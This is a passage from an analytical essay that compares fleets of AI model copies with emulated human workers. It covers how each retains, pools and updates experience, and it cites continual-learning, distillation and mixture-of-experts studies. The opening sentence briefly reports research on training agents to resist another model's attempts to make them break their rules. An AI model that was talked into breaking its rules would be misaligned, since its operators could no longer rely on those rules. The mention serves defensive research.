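Fallah and colleagues, by contrast, found that training the weights worked far better than putting examples in context when another model was trying to make an agent break its rules. To resist such attempts, an agent probably benefits less from knowing where things are than from a change in how it responds, so the better method may depend on what the copies need to learn.

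### When more experience makes agents worse

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of retaining experience on six kinds of work, including forecasting sales, exploring an unfamiliar database and playing poker. They ran each agent with and without its past experience, and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. The best result was only 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. The same model achieved 18.2% when it kept notes.

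Elaborate memory software didn't reliably do better than using the full history. With GPT-5.4, one system that extracts and retrieves memories scored 20.2%, about the same as the full history's 20.1%. Another, which maintains a written playbook, scored 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as the full history.

Sonnet's notes were very useful for some tasks and harmful for others. Its total score for sales forecasts rose from about 4.3 without the notes to 10.1 with them, out of 12, the best of any system. At poker, it won about 64% less with its notes than without them. Asawa and colleagues found that stored experience often led agents to overgeneralise or keep outdated beliefs. In the database task, for example, the tables' names and formats changed halfway through, so some of what the agents had learned was no longer true.

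A large fleet can't keep its full history in context. If each accountant produces 100,000 tokens of records a day, the 75,776 tokens that Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed for retained experience wouldn't hold a day's records from one copy, let alone from a thousand. Even in their small experiment, a context that dropped its oldest records to make room for new ones held experience from only about 6 of the 21 earlier code-repair tasks by the end. A fleet therefore has to summarise its records, search them, or both, and either step can lose information that a later copy needs.

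*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of updating a model as its work changed. One method, which repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions, gained almost 40 percentage points on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that when the work moved on to biology. It also learned changed facts from Wikipedia faster than any other method, but its score on facts that had not changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A store with separate entries should lose less of what was learned earlier, because adding a note about leases doesn't alter the note about trusts.

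Weight updates weren't always safer. One distillation method cut the model's score on the unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15, although it had retained old skills well when the subject changed. Reinforcement learning taught the model new facts without that loss, but did badly when the feedback was noisy. The test closest to ordinary office work was a series of linked steps in an email program. In that test, a written playbook raised a larger model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%.

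### What notes do well and badly

Letta's *Continual Learning in Token Space* (2025), a blog post by a company that makes memory software for agents, argues that written memories are easier to manage than weight changes because people can read, compare, delete and restore them. If the tax authority withdraws the lease rule, the firm can delete one note that afternoon. Removing the rule from a model's weights would take more training and another round of tests.

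A note helps only the copies that find it. In the earlier example, accountants met the lease rule 1,000 times, and a perfect record reduced the work from 2,000 hours to two. If the search finds the note nine times out of ten, the copies that miss it work the rule out again, and the total is about 202 hours, compared with 400 for the ems. The AI fleet takes less time than the ems only if its search succeeds more than about 80% of the time, before counting the time spent reading.

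Even the right note doesn't always help. *REM* (2026), a paper on coding agents, reports that reused experience rarely compounds in practice and that its value depends on the state of the agent receiving it. For example, a note about an unusual lease might help a copy that is stuck but distract one that is about to finish.

Some lessons are also hard to write down. Harrington and colleagues asked models to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Any one report contains very little evidence about this. The method that rewrote instructions produced generic advice about financial analysis and did worse on later years. A model that distilled each year's lessons into its weights eventually rose from near 50% to about 62% on future years.

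Physical skills are harder still to put into words. In *AdaRSI*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write procedures and software tools for directing a robot's movement model. These raised average success on 16 unfamiliar simulated kitchen tasks from 4.6% to 9.9%. The agent then looked for movements that stayed unreliable whatever instructions it gave, collected successful examples of them and trained a second movement model. Average success rose to 13.3%. On a bottle-recycling task, success rose from zero to 54%, with about half of the gain coming from a better procedure and the rest from the new weights. But training reduced success on some tasks, including washing fruit, where it fell from 48% to 32%.

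### Ems can write notes too

Ems could use an experience store too, writing notes, searching them and running one another's programs as office workers do now. They could be better at using notes than AI copies with fixed weights, because they would remember what they had read. Suppose finding and reading the lease note takes five minutes. The 200 ems who encounter the rule would spend about 19 hours altogether, including the two hours the first one took to work it out. The AI copies would spend about 85 hours, because they would have to read the note in all 999 later sessions. (They would probably read faster than that, but each reading would still use computing time and space in the context.) Spurs would also have to reread the note, since each one starts from the same template.

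Notes also let an em's owner combine what many copies have learned without understanding how brains store knowledge. If a thousand ems each write 100 words a day about what was new, they produce 100,000 words. One em reading 250 words a minute could finish that in six hours and 40 minutes, whereas reliving the work itself would take a thousand days. The owner could then save this em as the template for new copies. The template would have only what the others had managed to put into words, and only as much of that as a person can absorb from a day of reading.

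The ems already at work would still have to read the notes themselves. The owner could instead replace them with copies of the new template, but would lose whatever they hadn't written down. Once the owner of AI copies with fixed weights has saved the records of their work, a retrained version can replace all of them without a similar loss.

Copies of the retrained version no longer have to find or read the notes. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this by removing the retained experience from one agent that had also been retrained. Its success rate on code repairs it had already attempted fell from 43.8% to 32.1%, still higher than the 23.6% it achieved with the retained experience and its original weights.

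Letta expects agents to use both methods, keeping new lessons as text and training them into the weights once they have matured. The accounting firm could put the lease rule in its store in March, correct the note as more cases came in, and include it in the next version's training. Once tests showed the new version applied the rule correctly, the firm could remove the note to free space.

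## What pooling does to the cost of training a worker

Pooling saves almost nothing on a worker's initial training, because copying already spreads that training across many workers. For example, if an emulated person takes 1,000 hours to learn a job and the owner then makes 10,000 copies, the training comes to six minutes per copy, so pooling could save each copy no more than that.

A short training time per copy is mainly a reason to train more. A second 1,000 hours would add six minutes per copy, so it is worthwhile if it saves each copy more than six minutes over its career. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects firms to give AI workers ever deeper expertise, such as PhDs in every relevant field, because thousands of copies would share the cost. He also imagines a central model that keeps reabsorbing what its copies learn. He is only 25%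 sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. An em's owner could also spread the cost of deeper training across many copies, but has no known way to merge what those copies later learn back into one em.

Pooling matters after the copies start work, when it changes how quickly experience builds up, how broad it is, how many rare events it includes, and what it costs to update workers already on the job.

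### A million hours in four days

If 10,000 copies of an AI model work 100 hours each, they produce 1,000,000 hours of experience. An emulated person who works 12 hours a day for a century accumulates about 438,000.

| | Em at the end of training | Em after a century | Pooled fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of experience | 1,000 | 438,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected encounters with an event that occurs once per 100,000 hours | 0.01 | 4.4 | 10 |
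| Chance of never having met it | 99% | 1.3% | 0.005% |

AI copies that work around the clock finish their 100 hours in just over four days. Hanson's typical em, running a thousand times faster than a person, would need 36.5 days for its century. But Hanson expects an em's hardware cost to be roughly proportional to its speed, so the owner could run a thousand ems at human speed for the same money. A fast em also has to wait for anyone slower, and if a client takes a day to answer a letter, the em waits nearly three subjective years.

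The fleet's experience covers many clients but very little time. Its million hours might include 10,000 businesses, but only during four days in March. No copy would follow a client through a whole tax year, which an em at human speed would do a hundred times. For slow processes, a model may learn more from fewer copies working for longer than from the same number of hours packed into a week.

The fleet's ten encounters with the rare event are modestly more than the four or so an em would have in a century-long career, but few ems would be near the end of such a career. An em copy with 1,000 hours of training and 100 hours on the job has only about a 1% chance of having met the event. In a clan of 10,000 such copies, about ten would meet it during those 100 hours, and the other copies would not learn from it unless those ten told them.

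Updating is harder for ems because a clan that replaces its working copies with a better template loses what those copies learned locally. Suppose each copy knows things about its own clients that would take 40 hours to relearn, and the new template gets 2% more done per hour. Each replacement then has to work 2,000 hours to make up the loss. Clan size doesn't change this figure, since every copy has its own 40 hours to lose. The owner could keep the old copies and use the new template only for new ones, but then the improvement spreads no faster than the old copies retire. Spurs and AI copies with fixed weights have no local learning to lose.

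### How much a model learns from an hour

The comparison so far treats an hour of experience as equally useful to an em and to a model. Let *q* be the fraction of what an em would learn from an hour of work that a model learns from the same hour. While one em learns an hour's worth, *N* copies gather *N* hours, and pooling extracts *Nq* hours' worth from them. The fleet learns faster than the em only if

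Nq > 1

With *q* = 0.001, a fleet of 10,000 copies learns ten times as fast as one em, and a fleet of 100 learns a tenth as fast. One em is the right comparison even for a large clan, because each em can directly use only what it has learned itself. *N* should be smaller than the number of working copies if some of them add nothing new, for example when a developer averages too many gradients in one step.

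At *q* = 0.001, the fleet's million hours teach the model what 1,000 hours would teach an em, which is enough to learn the job once. To match the em's whole career, each copy would have to work 43,800 hours, or five years around the clock. The fleet also loses its advantage in rare events. Ten encounters with an event teach the model a hundredth of what one encounter would teach an em, so the em knows better what to do about it even though the fleet has seen it more often.

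A low *q* also makes the initial training longer. If the model needs 1,000,000 hours to learn what an em learns in 1,000, the training comes to 100 hours per copy for 10,000 copies. With ten million copies, it falls back to six minutes per copy. Patel argues similarly in *The sample efficiency black hole* that nobody would train a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, but that developers can afford to train a model that way because what it learns will be used in billions of sessions.

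### Estimates of the gap

The largest estimates of how much more data models need than people come from language. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) puts the gap at four or five orders of magnitude. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He also notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and he thinks self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of life. Overall, he judges people to be thousands to millions of times more sample efficient, meaning they learn that much more from the same amount of data. If those ratios applied to learning on the job, a fleet would need thousands to millions of copies to keep up with one em.

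The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such comparisons are unfair because they set an educated person against a blank network. It cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise things like ladders and monsters. With the disguises, people took more than 20 minutes to finish the game, up from under two. The essay also points to EfficientZero V2, a program that learns Atari games from about two hours of play by building a model of the game and planning with it. Its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, though people did better on 11 of the 26 games.

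Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher whose views the essay disputes, replied that a gap remains even when people and models have had similar preparation. He argued that no one has a general learning program that could spend 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then learn to drive as well as a person with 30 hours in a car. Patel answers the same objection by arguing that a trained model still needs examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

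This last kind of learning matters most for a fleet, because its models already know a great deal and each gains something from one more hour of experience. The evidence differs greatly depending on whether the lesson must be stored in the model's weights.

Models can now learn about as fast as people within a single session, at least in some games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games whose rules players have to discover by acting, without instructions. It measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs, and its human baseline comes from people playing each game for the first time.

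- In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an AI agent cleared 143 of 183 levels in one run. On those levels, it used a median of 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline.
- One of the agents in *Tycho* (2026) used 57.2% of the baseline actions on the levels it completed.
- *DiG-bench* (2026) reports on five similar games written as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, in an average of 29 steps compared with 47 for people.

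The first two results leave out the levels that the agents failed, which makes the agents look better than they were. Still, on the levels they cleared, their *q* was about 1 or slightly more.

Training such lessons into the weights can lose most of them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could use past experiments to propose better ways of training language models. With 300 past records in context, the average score of the proposals rose from −7.94 to 4.04 on one group of tasks and from −4.18 to 4.03 on another. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred past proposals gave no consistent improvement, so its *q* was close to zero. A reinforcement-learning method that used only 200 real experiments did better than both.

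Distillation can preserve much more. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own experience. Across six text games, the trained model kept an average of about 90% of what it had gained from having that experience in context. If a model learned as fast in context as an em does and kept 90% of what it learned in its weights, *q* would be 0.9 and a fleet of two would be ahead. This is optimistic, because short games are much easier to learn from than months of client work. But the range from 0.9 down to 0.001 or less suggests that *q* depends as much on the training method, which a developer can change, as on the model.

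A low *q* doesn't prevent AI from replacing people, either. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a model could automate jobs quickly even if it stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people, because running another copy can cost far less than a salary. It predicts that people will keep an advantage in work that is expensive to automate and changes faster than developers can train models for it.

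### What an update costs

The owner of a fleet of AI copies pays for their work and then pays again to train the model's weights on what they learned, whereas an emulated person learns while working, at no extra cost to its owner.

Judging the records can be the largest part of that second cost. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which studies how AI agents recover from mistakes in long computer tasks, reports that using a language model to judge 184 attempts cost about $120, or 65 cents each. If the fleet's million hours were a million one-hour tasks, judging them all at that price would cost about $650,000. People who spent five minutes on each task would need 83,000 hours. A firm would therefore judge only a sample, perhaps 5,000 tasks for about $3,300, and miss some of the rare events that made the large record valuable. It could miss fewer by choosing unusual tasks first, if it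 had a cheap way to recognise them.

Cheap labels can also be wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes models that did poorly because non-experts had often mislabelled the training data. The team trained a model on the flawed labels, ran it on the same examples, and sent experts only those where the model's answer differed from the label. According to The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*, the experts were investors at Bridgewater, and the fine-tuned model reached 84.7% accuracy.

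The price of training itself varies widely with the size of the model and how much the update is meant to teach it. Each of four small training runs in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cost between $24 and $108 at $2 per GPU-hour (an hour's use of one specialised chip), excluding evaluation and discarded attempts. The main training run in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* used 64 GPUs for 18 hours, which would cost about $2,300 at the same price.

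In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how four AI agents turned a raw model with 4 billion weights into a general assistant in 104 hours. The project cost about $11,800, with $1,074 spent on running the agents and the rest on GPU time at $3.49 an hour. Of the GPU hours available, 54% went to training, 17% to generating practice answers and 22% to evaluation. Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion weights, over a thousand times as many, so updating them would cost far more.

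The cost also includes failed attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, AI companies use most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. A firm that counts only the final run will underestimate what its new version cost.

A firm also has to pay to test its best candidates more than once, because a developer who picks the highest scorer from many versions tends to pick a lucky one. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' project retested 23 of their best candidates, and 19 had lower average scores in the later tests. The average drop was only 0.4 points, but that could be the entire gain from a small update. Sending the new weights to every copy is cheap compared with testing, though any outside approval of the old version has to be renewed.

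### When an update pays for itself

An update improves every hour that every copy works until the next update. It pays for itself if

g × H > C

where *g* is the gain per copy-hour, *H* is the number of copy-hours until the next update, and *C* is the total cost of the update. Hours after the next update don't count, because that update could have included the same lessons.

Suppose an hour of a copy's work is worth $10 and an update makes it worth 1% more, so *g* is ten cents. If the update costs $11,800, as Zhou and colleagues' project did, it breaks even after 118,000 copy-hours.

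| Copies working around the clock | Time to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 years |
| 100 | 49 days |
| 1,000 | 4.9 days |
| 10,000 | 11.8 hours |

Size helps the AI fleet here in a way that it doesn't help an em clan, because the clan's main loss from updating is what each replaced copy had learned locally. It is also hard to get a useful update from a small fleet. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal from users of Cursor's coding model is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

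The gain also has to be measured against the best alternative to training. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) recommends comparing a trained model with an untrained one whose software and instructions the firm has kept up to date, and counting the costs of labour, computing, operation and failures for both. If a note in the experience store already provides most of the improvement, *g* is only what training adds beyond the note.

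Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that amount may be small. They compared two training methods with an experience store, using one model with 35 billion weights on web tasks and simulated household tasks.

| Method | Web tasks | Household tasks | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 25.0% | 66.4% | – |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 32.9% | 58.5% | $84 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.9% | 73.5% | $184 |
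| Experience store | 57.8% | 88.1% | – |

Fine-tuning made the model worse at the household tasks, so that update would not have recovered its cost however many hours the copies worked. The store's figures are averages over five rounds of the same tasks, but its first-round figures were already 54.8% and 86.6%. The store needed a second, smaller model to write the notes, and longer contexts cost money every time a copy reads them. Training a lesson into the model therefore becomes more attractive as the lesson gets older and more copies use it.

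Later improvements usually cost more than early ones. In Zhou and colleagues' project, the first $2,400 raised the model's score from about 16 to 60, and the last six points cost about $8,000. If each point were worth one cent per copy-hour, the early gain would break even after about 5,500 copy-hours and the last six points after about 133,000. A fleet of 100 copies would take a little over two days to recover the cost of the early gain and almost two months to recover the cost of the last six points, by which time a better base model might be available.

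The same quantities determine how often a fleet should update. Let *h* be the number of copy-hours the fleet works each day, and let *v* be the value per copy-hour of the lessons it gathers in a day. If the owner updates every *T* days, lessons wait an average of *T*/2 days before anyone can use them. The cost per day, counting both the updates and the waiting, is

C/T + hvT/2

This is lowest when

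T = √(2C / hv)

A fleet of 10,000 copies works 240,000 copy-hours a day. If each day's lessons are worth a tenth of a cent per copy-hour and an update costs $11,800, the fleet should update about every ten days. A fleet of 1,000 copies works a tenth as many hours and, if each day's lessons are also worth a tenth as much per copy-hour, should update about every 99 days. The larger fleet therefore updates ten times as often, and each of its copies spends less time working with outdated lessons.

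This formula assumes that lessons arrive steadily and keep their value. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) covers the harder case where the developer has to forecast how much a model will deteriorate and how much retraining will help, and it derives upper limits on the number of retrainings worth considering. Dividing the yearly cost of a model's mistakes by the cost of an update gives a rough limit. If mistakes cost a firm $100,000 a year and each update costs $11,800, more than eight updates a year would cost more than they save, even if they eliminated every mistake.

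Cheaper computing would raise that limit. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models the cost of a computer-vision system as several rounds of initial training followed by further rounds every year, with GPU prices falling over time. In the formula above, halving the cost of an update shortens the best interval from about ten days to seven. Cheaper GPUs would shorten it less for a firm that spends most of its update budget on expert reviewers.

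## Specialists, generalists and ways to recombine them

Spreading the time spent on training over many copies also makes very narrow training worthwhile. Suppose an emulated accountant takes a 1,000-hour course on leases that makes her 5% more productive. If she works 2,000 hours a year on leases, she gains the equivalent of 100 hours a year and needs ten years to recover the time. A thousand copies of her together recover it in under four days. The owner could train another copy on trusts and a third on farm subsidies, with similar returns.

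### Why ems specialise

One em still has reasons not to take all three courses, even though 3,000 hours of training is very little when a thousand copies share it. Each course uses up part of a single career, and earlier skills fade while the em studies later ones. She also has to keep up with every field she has learned. If each field needs 50 hours of study a year, an em with ten fields and every long-lived copy of her each spend 500 of their 2,000 working hours keeping up, compared with 50 for an em with one field.

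An owner would therefore train ems in branches. One em learns general accounting, and copies of her then specialize in leases, trusts or farm subsidies. Nobody knows how to merge these branches. If the owner later finds a better way to teach general accounting, the existing specialists don't benefit, and copies of an em taught the new way still have to take each specialist course.

Teams provide a mix of skills that no single em has. Hanson expects em firms to have more specific job roles than today's firms. He expects members of a work team to be alike in traits such as age but to differ in their sources of information and styles of thinking. In large labour markets, he expects team members to socialise mostly with one another and teams almost never to break up. In niche markets, colleagues would coordinate less about when to be copied or retire. Copying a whole team also copies its members'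 knowledge of whom to ask about what, but the specialists still have to explain things to one another.

### Four ways to organise an AI model

The developer of an AI model has more options. The simplest is to train one model on every job, so that all lessons go into the same weights. The developer can instead fine-tune a separate model for each job, which keeps the lessons apart but requires storing, testing and updating many models.

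Adapters, which are small sets of added weights, can keep jobs apart without a full model for each one. Much of a language model is large square tables of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. A common kind of adapter leaves the table fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Together these hold about 131,000 weights, less than 0.8% as many. A firm could run one base model and switch between a lease adapter and a trust adapter, although an adapter this small limits how the model can change.

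The last option is to put several expert parts inside one network, called a mixture of experts. At each layer, a small component called a router sends each token to the few parts it scores highest. Developers usually do this to save computing. For example, the larger model in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion for any one token. Developers normally train the parts together, and the parts needn't correspond to jobs, but a developer can instead train each part separately on one subject.

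### Transfer and interference

The best arrangement depends on whether learning one job improves performance at another (transfer) or worsens it (interference).

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both in a language model with 4 billion weights, using 5,000 problems each from maths, science, logic and puzzles. Training on logic alone raised the model's accuracy in maths by 24.2 percentage points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from training on maths. But training on maths raised accuracy in logic by only 9 points, compared with 76.6 from training on logic. The researchers suspect that the model had already seen a lot of maths in its original training, and that practising other kinds of reasoning brought out its ability in maths. This kind of transfer wouldn't spread new facts, so a model trained on trusts might reason better about leases but still wouldn't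 know the new lease rule.

The order of training made a large difference. Science accuracy was 38.3% after training on science alone. It fell to 25.4% if the model then trained on maths, but reached 40.8% if the maths came first. The team found similar effects with three subjects:

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
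| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| All three mixed together | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

Earlier training can also make a later job harder to learn. According to *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), a model trained on maths and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. In the opposite order, the maths score fell by only 1.3 points. The model trained on chat first gave more varied answers, which helped it explore during maths training.

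Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, looked inside a network for the cause of interference. They trained a model on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score fell from 66.5 after the maths stage to 57.7 at the end. Over the whole network, the gradients for maths and question answering were close to perpendicular, so the two subjects were not pushing the weights in opposite directions overall. When the researchers trained a separate specialist for each subject, the specialists changed mostly different units. Any two of them shared fewer than 19% of their most heavily changed units.

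However, the jobs used many of the same units when the model was running. About half of the units most active in either maths or question answering were among the most active in both. A change made for one job could therefore disturb the other, even though the changes for the two jobs were in different places. This is one way the merge *w* + *a* + *b* could fail.

A short refresher in maths repaired the damage, bringing the score back to 66.0 with little effect on the other subjects. Returning selected weights to their earlier values, without any training, recovered more than half of the maths accuracy lost to question answering.

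*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference when a model of similar size trained on maths, code, science, instruction following and tool use together. This model averaged 61.2 on nine tests, compared with 61.6 for a model distilled from five separately trained specialists, and mixed training took only 58% as much GPU time. But the mixed model was much worse at judging solutions by reading their full reasoning. It averaged 58.1, compared with 81.0 for the distilled model and 83.3 for the model they both started from. A firm that had copies check tax returns prepared by other copies could therefore be worse off with the mixed model.

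Training a model on a mix of subjects seems to prevent much of the interference that appears when it learns them in sequence, though Ding and colleagues found that a model trained this way still scored lower in maths than a specialist. But a working fleet gets its experience in sequence. It may see mostly tax returns in spring and mostly audits in autumn, so its developer has to mix the spring records into the autumn training.

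### Distilling specialists into one model

A developer can also let specialists learn separately and then combine them by distillation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model made by the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a procedure of this kind:

1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from many subjects.
2. Train copies of it separately by reinforcement learning, each on one kind of work, such as coding, web search or maths.
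3. Take another copy of the common model, the student, and have it attempt tasks of every kind.
4. Send each answer to the specialist for that kind of task, which acts as the teacher in token-by-token distillation, and repeat with new answers.

The training signal for each token is:

A = log(p_teacher / p_student) + α × A_outcome

Here p_teacher and p_student are the probabilities that the specialist and the student give to the token. If the student gives it 20% and the specialist 60%, the first term is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it only 5%, the term is about −1.4 and training makes the token less likely. In the second term, A_outcome measures how well the whole answer turned out, and α sets how much that counts. This term lets the student learn to do better than its teachers, whereas the first term alone could only train it to match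 them.

The student learns from its own answers, so it receives corrections in the situations it gets into. In an earlier method, the specialists write examples for the final model to imitate. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes doing this with specialists in six areas, including maths, programming and web search. The resulting model was "only marginally below" the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

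According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning in its next version with distillation from more than ten specialists, using the student's own answers. The new method compares the student's and specialist's probabilities for every possible next token, because estimates based only on the chosen token made training unstable. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) describes a compromise that uses four specialists and needs less computation. It compares the 32 tokens to which the specialist assigns the highest probabilities and treats all the others as one group.

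The MiMo report gives the clearest figures for what the combined model gained and lost. In this selection from its results, the best teacher for creative writing was the student itself, as it was before distillation:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (HMMT) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Programming problems | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Repairing real software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
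| Customer service with tools | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Finding facts on the web | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student scored above the best teacher on eight of the 12 tests and below it on four, so the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain is too strong. In web search, the student gained only about a third of the teacher's advantage, and its creative writing got worse. But it matched or nearly matched separate specialists in maths, programming and customer service with a single set of weights.

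Distillation depends on sending each task to the right teacher. A lease held in a family trust, for example, falls within two specialists' fields, and they may disagree about it. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that every such system has to decide which teacher is relevant, how much weight to give it and how to handle conflicts. The student can also drift on tasks that none of the specialists knows well. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 limits this drift by including a frozen copy of the student among the teachers.

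For ems, the closest equivalent to distilling several specialists into one student is an apprenticeship under each specialist in turn, which takes subjective time. An AI developer can replace every specialist in the fleet with the trained student and then branch again. The MiMo report proposes this cycle, with the distilled student as the starting point for stronger specialists.

### Combining parts without sharing data

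Distillation usually requires one developer to hold all the specialists and a suitable set of tasks. Several accounting firms might want a common model but be unable to show one another their clients' files. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed a mixture of experts for cases like this.

Everyone starts with the same public model. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and trains the copy on private data. The original feed-forward layers stay fixed, as do the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. During this training, a router learns when to use the private copy and when to use the public original. The owner then sends the trained copy and its row of router weights to the developer, who puts the original and all the private copies into one network. The private copies have never trained together, but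 each has learned to work with the same public original.

The team simulated private datasets for maths, code and educational text. They trained a specialist on each and compared ways of combining them with a public model of 7 billion weights:

| Model | Average, all tests | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Maths specialist | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code specialist | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
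| Average of the models' weights | 39.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| One model with all data, same computing | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| One model with all data, twice the computing | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo kept the maths specialist's ability but lost some of the code specialist's. On average, it did slightly better than a model trained on the combined data with the same amount of computing, which could process only half as much of the data. A model with enough computing to train on all the data did better than FlexOlmo, so keeping the data separate moderately reduced performance. Training each part alongside the public one was essential, since the average fell to 38.8 without it.

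An owner can also withdraw their part of the model. When Shi and colleagues took a larger version of the model and removed a part trained on news, it became worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. With a merged em, nobody would know how to remove one client's secrets from her memory.

The parts trained on private data can still leak some of it. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 maths documents, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation nearly matched the original. The extraction rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary model trained on the same data and 0.1% for a model that had never seen it. That may be acceptable for maths pages but not for private data such as tax returns, for which they recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any one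 record can affect the weights.

### Updating one subject at a time

Several of the same researchers later adapted this design to models that had already been trained to follow instructions. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added separately trained parts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a model with 7 billion weights. The combined model scored 49.1 on average. Retraining one model from an earlier checkpoint on everything gave 50.5. Training the original model further on the new subjects, but without the large bodies of specialist text used for the maths and code parts, gave 45.3. Averaging the weights of separate models that had been trained on that text gave only 6.5.

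Replacing the code part with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by more than two points. But adding the four parts had weakened the original model's chat ability, lowering its score from 48.9 to 38.7, below the fully retrained model's 43.2. The combined network is also larger, takes more compute to run, and needed at least four of its five parts active to work well. A developer who improves the original model has to retrain every specialist part, much as an em's owner has to repeat every specialist course after improving the general one.

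Morrison and colleagues argue that this approach saves a larger share of training as subjects accumulate. Retraining on everything whenever a subject is added makes the total amount of training grow as it did in the earlier example of monthly releases. If one subject takes one unit of training, adding 20 subjects one at a time takes 210 units, compared with 20 for separate parts. Adding them five at a time would take only 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 50 units. Much of the extra training therefore comes from retraining often, and it would be greatest for a firm that wants each week's lessons in its model the following week.

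### Does general knowledge make learning costlier?

O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, make a stronger claim, that "the cost of continual learning scales with generality." They argue that many of a network's memories depend on the same internal representations, so an update that changes those representations can damage other memories. An update to a model trained only on insurance claims can do little damage, but a model that covers every subject has to stay consistent across all of them, and they think this becomes difficult faster than the range of its knowledge grows. They point out that people keep learning for decades but specialise, and that a surgeon doesn't also know tax law and fluid dynamics. They expect thousands and eventually millions of specialised models, each learning within its own field, with a router choosing among them.

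They work for Baseten, a company that sells model hosting, and their essay describes serving thousands of models as the company's goal. It contains no measurements of how the cost grows. They also limit their claim. They consider continual learning essentially solved for narrow tasks with plenty of examples, such as summarising documents. The hard case is a model that does an employee's whole job and has to remember an instruction it received only once.

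A broad model can apply a lesson learned in one job to many others. A better way of reading contracts could help accountants, lawyers and property managers, but separate models would each have to learn it. A broad model also spreads the cost of each update over more copies, although a specialised model may be smaller and cheaper to train. *What fully automated firms will look like* takes a middle position, predicting that copies will specialise in complex skills but share most facts, because facts take up little room.

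A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose *k* jobs produce equally many lessons, and let *r* be the average effect of a lesson from another job, as a fraction of the effect of a lesson from the same job. Transfer makes *r* positive and interference makes it negative. Compared with a specialist, a broad model improves at each job by a factor of:

1 + (k − 1)r

With 20 jobs, the broad model learns each job 38% faster than a specialist would if *r* = 0.02, and 38% more slowly if *r* = −0.02. When there are many jobs, a very small average effect can therefore determine whether the broad model or a specialist learns faster. O'Neill and Partridge's argument implies that *r* falls as *k* grows.

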